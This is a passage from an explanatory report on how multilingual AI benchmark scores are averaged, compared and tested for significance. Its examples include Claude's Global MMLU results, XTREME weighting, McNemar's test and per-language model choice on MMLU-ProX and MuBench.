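An average of 69.1% over 11 languages doesn't guarantee a minimum score in any one language. A model could score 0% in one language and still reach that average by scoring about 76% in each of the other ten. An average close to 100% guarantees more, as the next example shows.

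### Claude's scores on Global MMLU

Some developers publish per-language scores, which show differences that an average would hide. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, has a table of results on Global MMLU, the multilingual test of academic knowledge described earlier. As of late November 2026, the table covers four Claude models in English and 14 other languages, and gives each score as a percentage of the same model's English score. The first column below shows the average of each model's 14 percentages.

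| Model | Average of 14 languages (%) | Swahili (%) | Yoruba (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Yoruba is the weakest language for all four models. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, averages 97.0% across the other 13 languages and scores 10 points lower in Yoruba, which reduces its overall average by only 0.7 points. Haiku's average is about 3 points below Fable's, but in Yoruba the gap is 11.5 points.

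If the models score no higher in any other language than in English, Fable's average alone implies a score of at least about 92% in each of the 14 languages, but Haiku's implies a minimum of only about 48%. The average is therefore informative about individual languages for Fable, the strongest model, but not for Haiku, the weakest.

The percentages are harder to interpret than ordinary scores because they are relative to English scores that Anthropic does not give. If Haiku answered 90% of the English questions correctly, 87.0% of that would be 78.3% in Yoruba. It would then make about 22 errors per hundred questions in Yoruba, more than twice the 10 it makes in English. Because the questions have four options, a model that knew no Yoruba would still get about a quarter of them right by guessing, which is 28% of an English score of 90%.

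The scores leave out questions that a safety filter blocked or the model did not answer, which can affect small differences. These make up as much as 1.7% of the questions behind any one figure, more than Fable's shortfall in Yoruba. If Fable had lost 1.7% of the Yoruba questions and none of the English ones, counting the lost questions as wrong would lower its Yoruba figure from 98.5% to 96.8%. All four models also ran at maximum reasoning effort, so the results are probably near the best customers can expect.

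The main limitation is the choice of languages. Global MMLU has 41 languages besides English, and the table includes only 14. The 27 missing languages include Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Nepali, Shona, Sinhala and Somali, as well as better-resourced languages such as Russian and Turkish. Yoruba and Swahili are the only sub-Saharan African languages in the table, and they have Haiku's two lowest scores. If Haiku scored as low on ten of the missing languages as it does on Yoruba, and the other 17 matched the rest of the table, its average over all 41 would be about 94.3%, two points lower, with no change in the model. This is only an illustration, since Anthropic has not published those scores, and it advises developers on the same page to test any language they need. The table also doesn't separate the questions labelled in Global MMLU as depending on cultural knowledge.

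Developers also report results when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, includes results on Global MMLU, INCLUDE and MILU, a knowledge test in Indian languages. These results take up parts of two of the card's more than 190 pages. The card states elsewhere that output quality varies by language, which an average cannot show. Many other releases do not name the languages tested.

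### Averaging over languages and then over tests

A suite of several tests needs another round of averaging. Hu and colleagues give each model one overall score on XTREME, and their tables imply the following formula:

overall score = (1/9) × Σ (average over the languages in test *t*)

The sum covers all nine tests. The score for each of the three question-answering tests is the mean of exact match, which gives credit only for the exact official answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. English counts as one of the languages, which raises XLM-R Large's XNLI average from 78.6% to 79.2% because English is the model's best language.

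For XLM-R Large, the nine test scores range from 55.1 on TyDiQA to 86.4 on PAWS-X, and their mean is 68.2. The same calculation reproduces the published overall scores of the other three models.

This method gives languages very unequal weights. Each test counts for a ninth of the overall score, and the languages in a test share that ninth equally. Burmese appears only in the name-finding test, WikiANN, which covers 40 languages, so its weight is 1/360. If XLM-R Large's Burmese score fell from 54.3 to zero, its overall score would drop by 0.15 points. German is in eight tests, several of which have few languages, so its weight is about 30 times that of Burmese. A developer who wants a higher XTREME score therefore has much more reason to improve German than Burmese.

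The nine scores are also on different scales. Guessing gets about 33% on XNLI but almost nothing on Tatoeba, where the model has to find a sentence's translation among up to a thousand candidates. Ten points on XNLI are not equivalent to ten points on Tatoeba, but they count equally in the overall score.

Averaging each language's results first, and then averaging across languages, would give each language the same weight. But the average for a language with one test is not comparable with the average for a language with eight, and changing the order of averaging cannot make up for the missing tests.

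### Why people still want one number

Someone choosing a model usually has to pick just one, and per-language scores often don't settle the choice. *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021) describes a researcher who tests two models on XNLI. Model A is better in 10 languages, model B is better in 3, and they tie in 2. To decide which model is better overall, the researcher needs a rule, such as averaging the scores.

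An average also fits in an abstract or a leaderboard, while a table of 40 languages for 10 models has 400 entries that few people will read. Chance affects an average less than it affects any one language's score, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. An improvement too small to detect in any one language may therefore be clear in the average.

If one model is at least as good as another in every language, which economists call Pareto dominance, any weighted average will favour it or show a tie. In Choudhury and Deshpande's review, new models often dominated their predecessors on XNLI, but much less often across several tests. XLM-R Large had the highest average on all nine XTREME tests, but was at least as good as its rivals in every language on only five. On the other four, its lead depended on giving every language equal weight.

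Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers combining language scores usually used the plain average without explaining why. The average is a reasonable choice for someone who cares equally about every language in the test and accepts that gains in one can make up for losses in another, but few users of a model fit that description.

### Judging a model by its lowest score

Choudhury and Deshpande propose choosing the model whose lowest score in any language is highest. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the people who are worst off.

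One argument for ranking models by their lowest language score does not depend on any view about fairness. Suppose a developer knows that some languages will matter more than others but not which, perhaps because the product's users will change. The right score would be a weighted average with unknown weights. The worst possible weights put everything on the model's weakest language, so the model that does best in the worst case is the one with the highest minimum score. The rule therefore suits a cautious developer but is probably too pessimistic for one who already knows which languages the users speak.

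The choice of rule can make a large difference. The table compares XLM-R Large with MMTE, the text-reading half of a Google translation model, using figures that Choudhury and Deshpande took from an earlier version of the XTREME results.

| Test | XLM-R average | XLM-R lowest | MMTE average | MMTE lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 72.6 | 15.9 | 72.3 | 43.1 |
| TyDiQA | 65.1 | 31.9 | 58.1 | 49.9 |
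| WikiANN | 65.4 | 1.3 | 58.3 | 3.9 |
| XQuAD | 76.6 | 59.3 | 64.4 | 48.4 |

XLM-R has the higher average in every row, but MMTE has the higher minimum in the first three. On part-of-speech tagging, the averages are almost identical, but the minimums differ by 27 points. MMTE is the safer choice for that task if your language might be one of the weak ones.

The WikiANN row shows the rule's main weakness. Both lowest scores are for Thai, where the test is probably faulty, so they are a poor reason to choose MMTE. An average reduces the effect of a faulty test, just as it reduces the effect of a weak language, but the minimum depends entirely on one score. Choudhury and Deshpande recommend examining unusually high or low scores first and leaving out languages whose test items are unreliable.

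A ranking by average score can use each model's lowest score to break ties. A ranking by lowest score can break ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on.

Raising the lowest score can lower the highest. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) describes an experiment that applied Rawls's principle to an autocomplete program. The fairer version was less accurate for Standard American English and more accurate for African American English. The paper also discusses whether predictive accuracy is itself a fair measure, since it could be biased against some groups of speakers. The same question applies to any combined score based on translated American test items, whatever the formula.

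### Judging a model by how equal its scores are

Another approach is to aim for equal performance in every language. In *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, Rust and Søgaard (2023) define linguistic fairness as zero variance in a model's errors across languages. They credit the definition to Choudhury and Deshpande, who call equal accuracy a desirable long-term goal but in fact recommend raising the lowest score. Choudhury and Deshpande argue that insisting on equality may lead people to choose a model that is worse overall, especially when languages have very different amounts of training data.

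However, equality doesn't require good scores. Rust and Søgaard point out that a model giving random answers satisfies their definition, because it does equally badly in every language.

XCOPA provides a real example close to this. When Ponti and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-R Large on only 400 English questions, it scored 53.0% in English and between 48.0% and 56.0% in the other 11 languages, for an average of 52.4%. After training on many more English questions, the same model reached the 69.1% average described above.

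| Measure | 400 training questions | Many more training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 11 languages | 52.4% | 69.1% |
| Average gap to English | 0.6 points | 15.1 points |
| Standard deviation | 2.3 points | 9.3 points |
| Lowest score | 48.0% | 52.0% |

The nearly useless model is far fairer when judged by the gap and the standard deviation, but the better model has a higher average and a higher lowest score. A measure of equality is therefore only meaningful next to a measure of how good the scores are.

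Khanuja and colleagues make this pairing explicit. They report the speaker-weighted average together with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For scores *s* in *n* languages, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n² × average)

An increase in average performance can come entirely from languages that were already doing well. The Gini coefficient, *G*, measures how unequal the scores are, using the differences between every pair of languages. It is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when a single language has all the points. Unlike the standard deviation, it has a fixed range and does not change when every score is multiplied by the same number.

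The Gini coefficient understates inequality between languages on tests where guessing earns points, because adding the same amount to every score lowers the coefficient. On XCOPA, every language gets about 50 points from guessing, and the better XLM-R model has a coefficient of only 0.07. Counting only the points above 50 raises it to 0.25. Comparisons of Gini coefficients between tests with different guessing rates are therefore unreliable.

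### Adjusting for the difficulty of the tests

*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) deals with the problem that different languages appear in different tests. It uses 1,364 results from MEGA, a 2023 study of 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Haitian Creole averaged 73.0 and ranked tenth among 53 languages, ahead of Spanish and German, because it appeared only in XCOPA, which was easy for many of the models.

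Their method estimates how much of each score is due to the language, the test and the model:

s = μ + α + β + u + ε

Here μ is the overall level, α is the effect of the language, β is the effect of the test, *u* is the effect of the model, and ε is whatever remains. If models tend to score high on XCOPA in every language, β for XCOPA is high, and the formula no longer credits Haitian Creole for it. They derive three measures from the estimates:

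- Language potential is μ + α + the average of β over all tests. It estimates what a typical model would score in the language on a typical test.
- The performance realisation ratio is *s* / (μ + α + β), a model's actual score divided by what a typical model would get in the same language on the same test. A ratio above 1 means that the model did better than expected.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their mean. A lower value means that the model's performance, relative to expectations, is more even across languages and tests.

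After the adjustment, Haitian Creole fell from 10th place to 34th, with a potential of 58.5, and Burmese fell from 31st to 51st. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen repeated the analysis on XTREME-R and found a similar ranking (a rank correlation of 0.87 over 50 languages), so the result does not depend only on the MEGA data.

They also found that a model with a higher overall score need not have smaller disparities:

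| Model | Average ratio | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 with translate-test | 1.11 | 0.10 |

GPT-4 did better overall than the much smaller mBERT and mT5-Base, but its results were less even across languages. Translating the questions into English first made its results much more even. Among OpenAI's own models, the newer ones were both better and more even, and the Claude table has the same pattern. A better average therefore doesn't always mean smaller gaps, but the 2023 results are weak evidence that today's strongest models have larger ones. Differences between languages also have to shrink as scores approach the maximum.

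A coefficient of variation covers only the languages and tests for which a model has results. The lowest in the study, 0.08, belongs to MuRIL, a model built for Indian languages, and is not directly comparable to that of a model tested in many more languages.

The measures also use what existing models achieve as the standard of comparison. The potential of Wolof, a West African language, is 22.9, compared with 77.7 for English. A model that reached exactly these levels would get a ratio of 1 in both languages and count as perfectly even, although it would be of little use in Wolof. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen chose this standard because they consider equal scores unrealistic while languages have such unequal resources. Their measures help judge whether a developer has done as well as others could, but a user deciding whether a model is good enough in Wolof needs its actual score.

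The formula also assumes that a test's difficulty relative to other tests is the same in every language. A bad translation in one language breaks this assumption. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen discuss adding a term for such cases but did not have enough data to do so, because many benchmark reports give only averages over languages.

### What to publish beside an average

Readers can't work out a model's result in a particular language from a pooled score, so every average should be accompanied by the per-language scores, in an appendix if necessary. Ponti and colleagues did this for XCOPA, so readers can see that the model was close to guessing in Quechua. The scores should include the percentage of correct answers in English, because gaps and ratios are hard to interpret without it.

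A reader also needs to know which languages the average includes, whether English is one of them, whether it gives equal weight to languages or to items, and how many questions it leaves out. If the average covers only some of a test's languages, the developer should explain why it left out the others. The developer should also report the guessing rate, since 52% is close to chance on XCOPA, which has two options per question, but well above chance on a test with four.

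Developers already publish this kind of detail for other results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports health scores adjusted for answer length, with the unadjusted score and average length beside each one. On one test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 adjusted and 64.1 unadjusted, with an average length of 3,228 characters. The card also shows how performance changes with reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

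If a report has room for only one line, the most useful additions to the average are the lowest score and the number of languages. For Haiku 5.5, that line could be "96.3% of its English score on average over 14 of 41 languages, lowest 87.0% in Yoruba", followed by the English score, which Anthropic's table omits.

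## Telling a real gap from chance

A model's score in a language depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. On a different set of 500 items of the same kind, the same model would get a slightly different score. To judge whether a gap of a few points between two languages is real, a reader needs to know how large these chance differences can be.

### The margin on one score

If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent items right, the standard error of its score is

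SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical size of the chance difference between a model's score on a test and its score on an unlimited supply of such items. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the test score to 1.96 above it. If researchers drew many tests of the same kind and computed the interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's score on the unlimited supply.

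| Test | Items per language | Score (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | 5,010 | 80 | ±1.1 |
| XCOPA | 500 | 70 | ±4.0 |
| XCOPA | 500 | 50 | ±4.4 |
| MGSM | 250 | 95 | ±2.7 |
| MGSM | 250 | 70 | ±5.7 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual contexts?* (2025), whose tests had up to 500 items per language, concludes that 250 are enough for reliable results. That holds only for detecting large gaps, because a score near 50% on 250 items has a margin of error of about 6 points.

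A score of 54% on XCOPA means 270 right answers out of 500. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.6% to 58.4%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed every answer would score at least 4 points above or below 50% about 8% of the time, so 54% is weak evidence of any ability. Guessing becomes an unlikely explanation at about 55%.

The margin on a difference between two scores is wider, because both are uncertain:

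SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The 9.4-point gain in Haitian Creole described earlier came from the best of five methods that Ponti and colleagues tried. That method scored 58.6%, and the other four between 55.2% and 56.4%. The margin of error on a difference between two of these scores is about 6 points, so the gain is probably real, but we can't tell from the published percentages which of the five methods is best.

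These margins account only for chance in which items the test includes. They don't capture errors such as a mistranslated item, which lowers the score on every run.

### Why a pooled score looks more precise

An XCOPA average over 11 languages is based on 5,500 answers, so the formula gives it a margin of only 1.3 points near 50%. In Ponti and colleagues' tests, mBERT, an early multilingual model, averaged 54.1% after training on 400 English questions. That average is clearly above guessing, but a score of 54.1% in a single language would not be.

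Some of the extra precision is genuine, but it belongs to the average and says nothing more about Quechua. The rest is an illusion, because the 5,500 answers come from only 500 questions. A question that confuses a model in Thai is more likely to confuse it in Turkish as well, so the 11 versions are not 11 independent samples. The variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is larger than the simple formula implies by a factor of

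1 + (k − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of languages and ρ is the correlation between a model's results on the same item in two languages. If ρ were 1, ten more translations would add no information, and the margin on the XCOPA average would be 4.4 points, as for a single language.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 0.86 points for Anthropic models on MGSM when the 2,500 translated questions are treated as independent. The standard error rises to 1.62 points when the questions are grouped into 250 clusters, each containing one question in all its translations. This implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.28 between translations of the same question, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. With the same correlation, the margin on the XCOPA average would be about 2.6 points, twice what it would be if the questions were independent.

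The bootstrap is another way to get the right margin. The researcher draws items at random from the test, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, then recomputes the score. The spread of scores over many of these resamples shows the uncertainty. For a parallel test, the researcher should draw each question together with all its translations, as *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) does with 1,500 resamples over 22 languages.

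Even with the right margin of error, an average is a poor guide to a model's score in any one language, because scores vary far more between languages than between repeated tests of one language. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four small prompted models on the 12 languages of XQuAD, the question-answering test described earlier. The standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Within a language, the variation from the choice of items and randomness in the model's answers averaged only 0.7 to 1.5 points.

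Two of the models that Sälevä and colleagues compared, Clarus-7B and gemma2-9b, differ by only about 0.3 points on average over the 12 languages. Clarus is significantly better in English, Russian, Spanish and Thai, gemma is significantly better in Chinese, German, Turkish and Vietnamese, and the other four languages show no clear difference. When Sälevä and colleagues simulated repetitions of the experiment, Clarus had the higher plain average in about three-quarters of them, but gemma had the higher geometric mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, in 95%. Neither average shows which model is better in a particular language, such as Turkish.

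### Testing the same items in two languages

Parallel items allow a more sensitive comparison than two separate margins, because the reader can check what happened to each item. McNemar's test does this. Here is an invented example, in which one model answers 500 parallel items in English and Swahili:

| | Right in Swahili | Wrong in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 370 | 40 |
| Wrong in English | 20 | 70 |

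The model scores 82% in English and 78% in Swahili. The margin on a difference between two independent scores would be about 5 points, so the 4-point gap could be chance. McNemar's test works as follows:

1. Set aside the 440 items on which the results agree, since they do not favour either language.
2. Count the 60 items on which the results differ. English wins 40 and Swahili 20.
3. If the model were equally good in both languages, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss. Work out how often 60 tosses would split 40 to 20 or more unevenly, in either direction.

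The p-value for this gap is 0.013. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap counts as larger than chance. The paired margin is about 3 points, which puts the gap between 1 and 7 points.

The test works equally well for comparing two models on the same items in one language. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses it to compare a Yiddish model with a Llama model, and notes that pairing makes the test more powerful by controlling for how hard each item is.

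McNemar's test needs the result on every item, which developers rarely publish. It also needs enough items on which the results differ. With only five such items, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.06. In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on one set of German questions, but the p-value was 0.39.

Miller gives a formula for the number of items a comparison needs. Under assumptions close to the invented example, detecting a true gap of 3 points in 80% of attempts takes about 970 items. By the same formula, the smallest gap a comparison can detect that reliably is about 4 points on XCOPA (500 items), about 6 points on MGSM (250 items), and a little over 1 point on XNLI (5,010 items).

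A statistically significant gap between languages can still come from the translation instead of the model. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on the same items from XNLI and Belebele, a reading comprehension test, in English and in two translations, one by humans and one by a language model. The models' average score on XNLI was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the machine translations and 81.2% on the human ones, so the gap to English was 4.1 points with one translation and 10 points with the other. Scores were higher on the machine translations in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was significant in 12 of them under a paired bootstrap over items. The consistent direction is stronger evidence that the translation affects scores than any one of the 12 significant results, although the 23 comparisons are not independent.

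### Comparing many languages at once

A significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 comparisons where there is no real difference. The chance of at least one false alarm in *N* independent comparisons is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^N

If two models are equally good in all 14 languages of a benchmark, and each language is tested independently at the 5% significance level, there is a 51% chance that at least one language will show a significant difference. For 100 comparisons, the chance is 99.4%, as Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) report in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*. They warn against the common practice of counting the datasets on which a result reaches significance.

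The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, N. It remains valid when the comparisons depend on one another, as they do on a parallel test. The Holm correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) applies it to 20 comparisons between English and Indian languages.

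If Swahili in the invented example were one of 11 languages compared, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0045 to count as significant, so the result of 0.013 would no longer qualify. This correction is needed when someone scans a table and picks the language with the largest gap, but not when they decided in advance to look only at Swahili.

The lowest score in a table also tends to be partly bad luck. If a model's true ability on XCOPA were exactly 70% in all 11 languages, its lowest score would still average about 67%. A low score that stands out on one test should be checked on another before anyone concludes that the model is weak in that language.

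When making many comparisons, many researchers use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results rather than the chance of getting any false alarm. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies it to comparisons between languages and finds 46 of 84 significant for one measure of a model's confidence. At the 5% level, about two of the 46 would be false alarms.

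### Differences between training runs

A score can also change even when the test stays the same. Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Use English Dev*, showed this for the older procedure of fine-tuning a model in English and testing it in other languages. They fine-tuned mBERT ten times on the same English data, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training examples. In each run they saved many versions of the model, called checkpoints, and kept the one that did best on English development items. This was standard practice because using any data from the test language would have broken the zero-shot rule.

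The ten chosen models scored within 0.9 points of one another in English, but their XNLI scores ranged over 4.3 points in Thai, 3.9 in Urdu and 3.1 in Swahili. The range was more than 2.5 points in 8 of the 14 languages, according to the paper's table (its text gives seven). On MLDoc, a document classification test, French scores ran from 63.4% to 78.4%. Four published papers had also reported MLDoc results for the same model, and their Japanese scores differed by 16.7 points.

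Within a single run, the Spanish and Japanese scores also swung by several points from one checkpoint to the next while the English score stayed level. Keung and colleagues took pairs of checkpoints and measured how often the one that was better in English was also better in the test language. On XNLI this happened 44% of the time for Swahili, 42% for Vietnamese and 35% for Turkish, all below the 50% expected by chance. Scores on development items in the test language identified the better checkpoint 85% to 93% of the time in these three languages. English scores were probably a poor guide because the model loses some of its knowledge of other languages as it trains on English alone.

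"Don't Use English Dev" (Keung et al., 2020) recommends publishing a second score beside the usual one, taken from the checkpoint that does best on development items in the test language. Many older XNLI comparisons rest on gains of a point or two from a single run, which could easily be luck.

Fine-tuning results still vary unpredictably between runs with larger models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model in Greek with three random seeds. Two runs scored about 76% and the third scored 68.7%, a gap larger than the effect of any change to the data or training method. Detecting the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs of each version.

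### Differences between repeated answers

Even without retraining, a model's answers usually contain some randomness. Sälevä and colleagues had each model answer every question five times. The standard deviation of a language's score across the five runs averaged 0.4 to 0.8 points and was 1.25 at most. This variation is small compared with most gaps between languages, but it matters for gaps of a point or two.

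A model's answers can vary more from one attempt to the next in some languages than in others. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models 40 short comprehension questions in each of 12 languages, asking every question three times in each of 40 runs. They counted a model as stable on a question when its three answers were all right or all wrong. GPT-4o's stability varied considerably between languages, and Grok-3's varied least. A single run may therefore be less reliable in one language than in another.

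Repeating questions reduces this randomness but cannot make up for having too few of them. Moskvina and colleagues collected 5,040 answers per language from each model, including answers to two attention checks. If those answers were independent, the standard error of GPT-4o's 59% in Japanese would be about 0.7 points. After accounting for the repeated questions, they estimated it at 4.4 points. Miller reaches the same conclusion theoretically. If questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds.

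### When a test is nearly solved

A test is saturated when models get almost everything right, leaving too few errors to compare. On the corrected MGSM, 9 of the 11 models that Peter and colleagues tested make at most two errors in 250 English questions. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model, scores 100% in English, and GPT-5 scores 99.6%. That is a difference of one question, which is too small to show that Gemma is better at math.

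The simple margin formula also fails near 100%. For GPT-5's 249 right answers out of 250, it gives an interval that extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from about 97.8% to 99.9%, and GPT-5's French score of 98.4% falls inside it. The three-question gap would not be significant on McNemar's test, however much the two sets of errors overlapped.

When the best models miss only one to six questions, faulty items can account for most of their errors. GPT-5 made six errors in English before the correction and one afterwards. A few ambiguous questions can therefore determine which model or language appears to lead.

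Saturation depends on the model and the language. Some smaller models are still weak in certain languages on the corrected MGSM, as GPT OSS 20B is in Swahili, so the test remains useful for finding these weaknesses. For the strongest models, a score near 100% in French is good evidence that they can solve school problems in French, but no evidence that they would do equally well on harder material. Peter and colleagues say that tests with more room for improvement might still reveal large gaps.

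The usual response is to make the test harder. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) has models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scores how much of the meaning survives. On the first set of 100 sentences, four strong models all scored between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. The team tried 133 new sentences and used 22 of them to replace the least informative originals, but the scores stayed close together. The main results now use the 50 sentences that were hardest for those four models, on which all tested models score between 0.40 and 0.82 on a scale of 0 to 1.

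Choosing items this way restores the differences between models but can bias the comparison. The 50 sentences were chosen because those four models did badly on them, sometimes through bad luck, so the four will tend to score slightly lower than equally good models that weren't used to choose the sentences.

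## Choosing a model for one language

Someone choosing a model for Swahili or Burmese may have little information except a leaderboard that ranks models by their average score over many languages. That ranking is a reliable guide to one language only if the top model also leads in that language. Three large benchmarks publish enough per-language scores to check how often it does.

### How often the best average wins

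*MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang et al., 2025) extended a hard English knowledge test to 29 languages, with the same 11,829 questions in each, and tested 36 models. Each question has ten options, so guessing earns about 10%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, other models checked the translations, and professional translators rated samples in 15 of the languages. The table shows the three models with the highest averages.

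| Model | Average of 29 languages (%) | English | Swahili | Bengali | Zulu | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 66.6 | 67.3 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 74.9 | 80.7 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 71.9 | 72.2 | 65.0 | 43.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Qwen3 by 0.6 points on average and by 4.2 in Swahili, but trails it by 11.2 in Bengali. With this many questions, chance can't explain a difference of 11 points. The average hides the reversal as follows:

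1. In Zulu, Wolof and Yoruba, DeepSeek-R1 is ahead by 20.9, 21.7 and 7.7 points. Spread over 29 languages, these three leads add 1.7 points to its average advantage.
2. In the other 26 languages taken together, Qwen3 is ahead by an average of 1.3 points, which takes 1.1 points off that advantage.
3. The remainder is the 0.6-point lead on the leaderboard.

Qwen3 scores higher than DeepSeek-R1 in 16 of the 29 languages but has a lower average. If a company chose DeepSeek-R1 for a Bengali product because of its average, it would be using a model that scores 11 points below Qwen3 in that language. In Zulu, Qwen3 scores 21 points below DeepSeek-R1, so choosing it because it leads in more languages would also be a mistake. GPT-4.1 ranks third on average but second in Swahili.

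The average is a better guide when the lead is large compared with how much it varies between languages. GPT-4.1 leads the older GPT-4o by 11.6 points on average. Its smallest lead is 4.1 points, in Marathi, so the model with the higher average is also the better one in every language tested. Even when models are closely matched, choosing by the average usually loses few points. Of the 15 models in the paper's main table, DeepSeek-R1 is the best in only 12 languages, but in 10 more it is within two points of the best. The larger losses are in a few languages, mostly South Asian ones, and a buyer has to check a language's own row to know whether it is one of them.

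A low score in one language may still be due to a scoring error. DeepSeek-R1 beats DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, in almost every language, but scores 3.2 points lower in Bengali. It would be worth reading some of R1's Bengali replies, because a scoring program that couldn't read Bengali numerals once halved another model's score.

Xuan and colleagues describe gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages, which is the difference between the best score by any model in French and Indonesian (81.3%) and the best in Yoruba (57.0%). DeepSeek-R1 has the best score in all three languages, so 24.3 points is also its own gap. Other models have much larger gaps. For example, Qwen3-235B scores 44 points lower in Wolof than in Italian.

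Turning reasoning on or off can matter as much as the choice of model. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B rose from 56.3% to 70.8% in Swahili, a gain larger than the gap between any two of the top three models in that language. But the smaller Qwen3-32B fell from 25.7% to 18.8% in Yoruba with reasoning on. A reasoning model's leaderboard score is therefore a poor guide for someone who plans to turn reasoning off to save money.

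Xuan and colleagues also offer a shorter version for quick testing, with 588 scored questions per language. It preserves the overall ranking well but is much less reliable for a single language, where a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 3.7 points. On that version, DeepSeek-R1's lead over Qwen3 in Swahili would be hard to tell from chance.

### Models made for a group of languages

Some developers take a general model and train it further on the languages of one region. *MuBench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easiest to see whether this helps in a given language. It extends 12 English tests to 61 languages, with 64,291 items in each language and 3.9 million samples in total. When the team dropped an item in one language because of a poor translation or a cultural reference, it dropped the item in all of them, so every language has the same items.

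Two families of specialised models in the study are built on Qwen2.5, a general model. Sailor2 targets 13 Southeast Asian languages and Babel the 25 most widely spoken languages. The scores below are averages over the tests, and those in the second column were calculated from the rounded scores in the paper's chart.

| Model | Average of 61 languages (%) | English | Swahili | Burmese | Korean | Chinese |
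|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43 | 57 | 33 | 32 | 48 | 56 |
| Babel-9B | 43 | 57 | 45 | 37 | 48 | 47 |
| Sailor2-8B | 40 | 54 | 32 | 41 | 37 | 51 |
| Sailor2-20B | 47 | 59 | 36 | 46 | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 53 | 62 | 42 | 43 | 57 | 62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 59 | 50 | 46 | 55 | 55 |

Qwen2.5-7B shows almost no ability in Swahili or Burmese, where its scores are close to the little under 30% that guessing would earn on this mix of tests. Sailor2-8B, which is based on that model, gains 9 points in Burmese, 8 in Khmer and 10 in Javanese, but it loses 11 points in Korean and Polish and is no better in Swahili. Babel-9B has the same average and English score as Qwen2.5-7B, but it scores 12 points higher in Swahili. It also scores 9 points lower in Chinese, so a specialised model can get worse even in a language it targets.

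The advantage of regional models depends on which general models are available. Qwen2.5-72B, a general model more than three times the size of Sailor2-20B, beats it by about 6 points on average but loses to it by 3 in Burmese. Gemma 3 27B, another general model, matches Sailor2-20B in Burmese and beats it by 14 points in Swahili. It also ties with Qwen2.5-72B on average and beats it by 8 points in Swahili. A regional model is therefore worth trying in the languages it covers, in comparison with the newest general models as well as the one it was built from.

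Han and colleagues tested the open models as base models, mostly by checking which answer each model gave the highest probability. Assistant versions of these models will probably get different absolute scores and may rank in a different order. GPT-4o did the translations, and native speakers checked them in 17 of the languages, but not in Swahili or Burmese. Some translation errors may remain.

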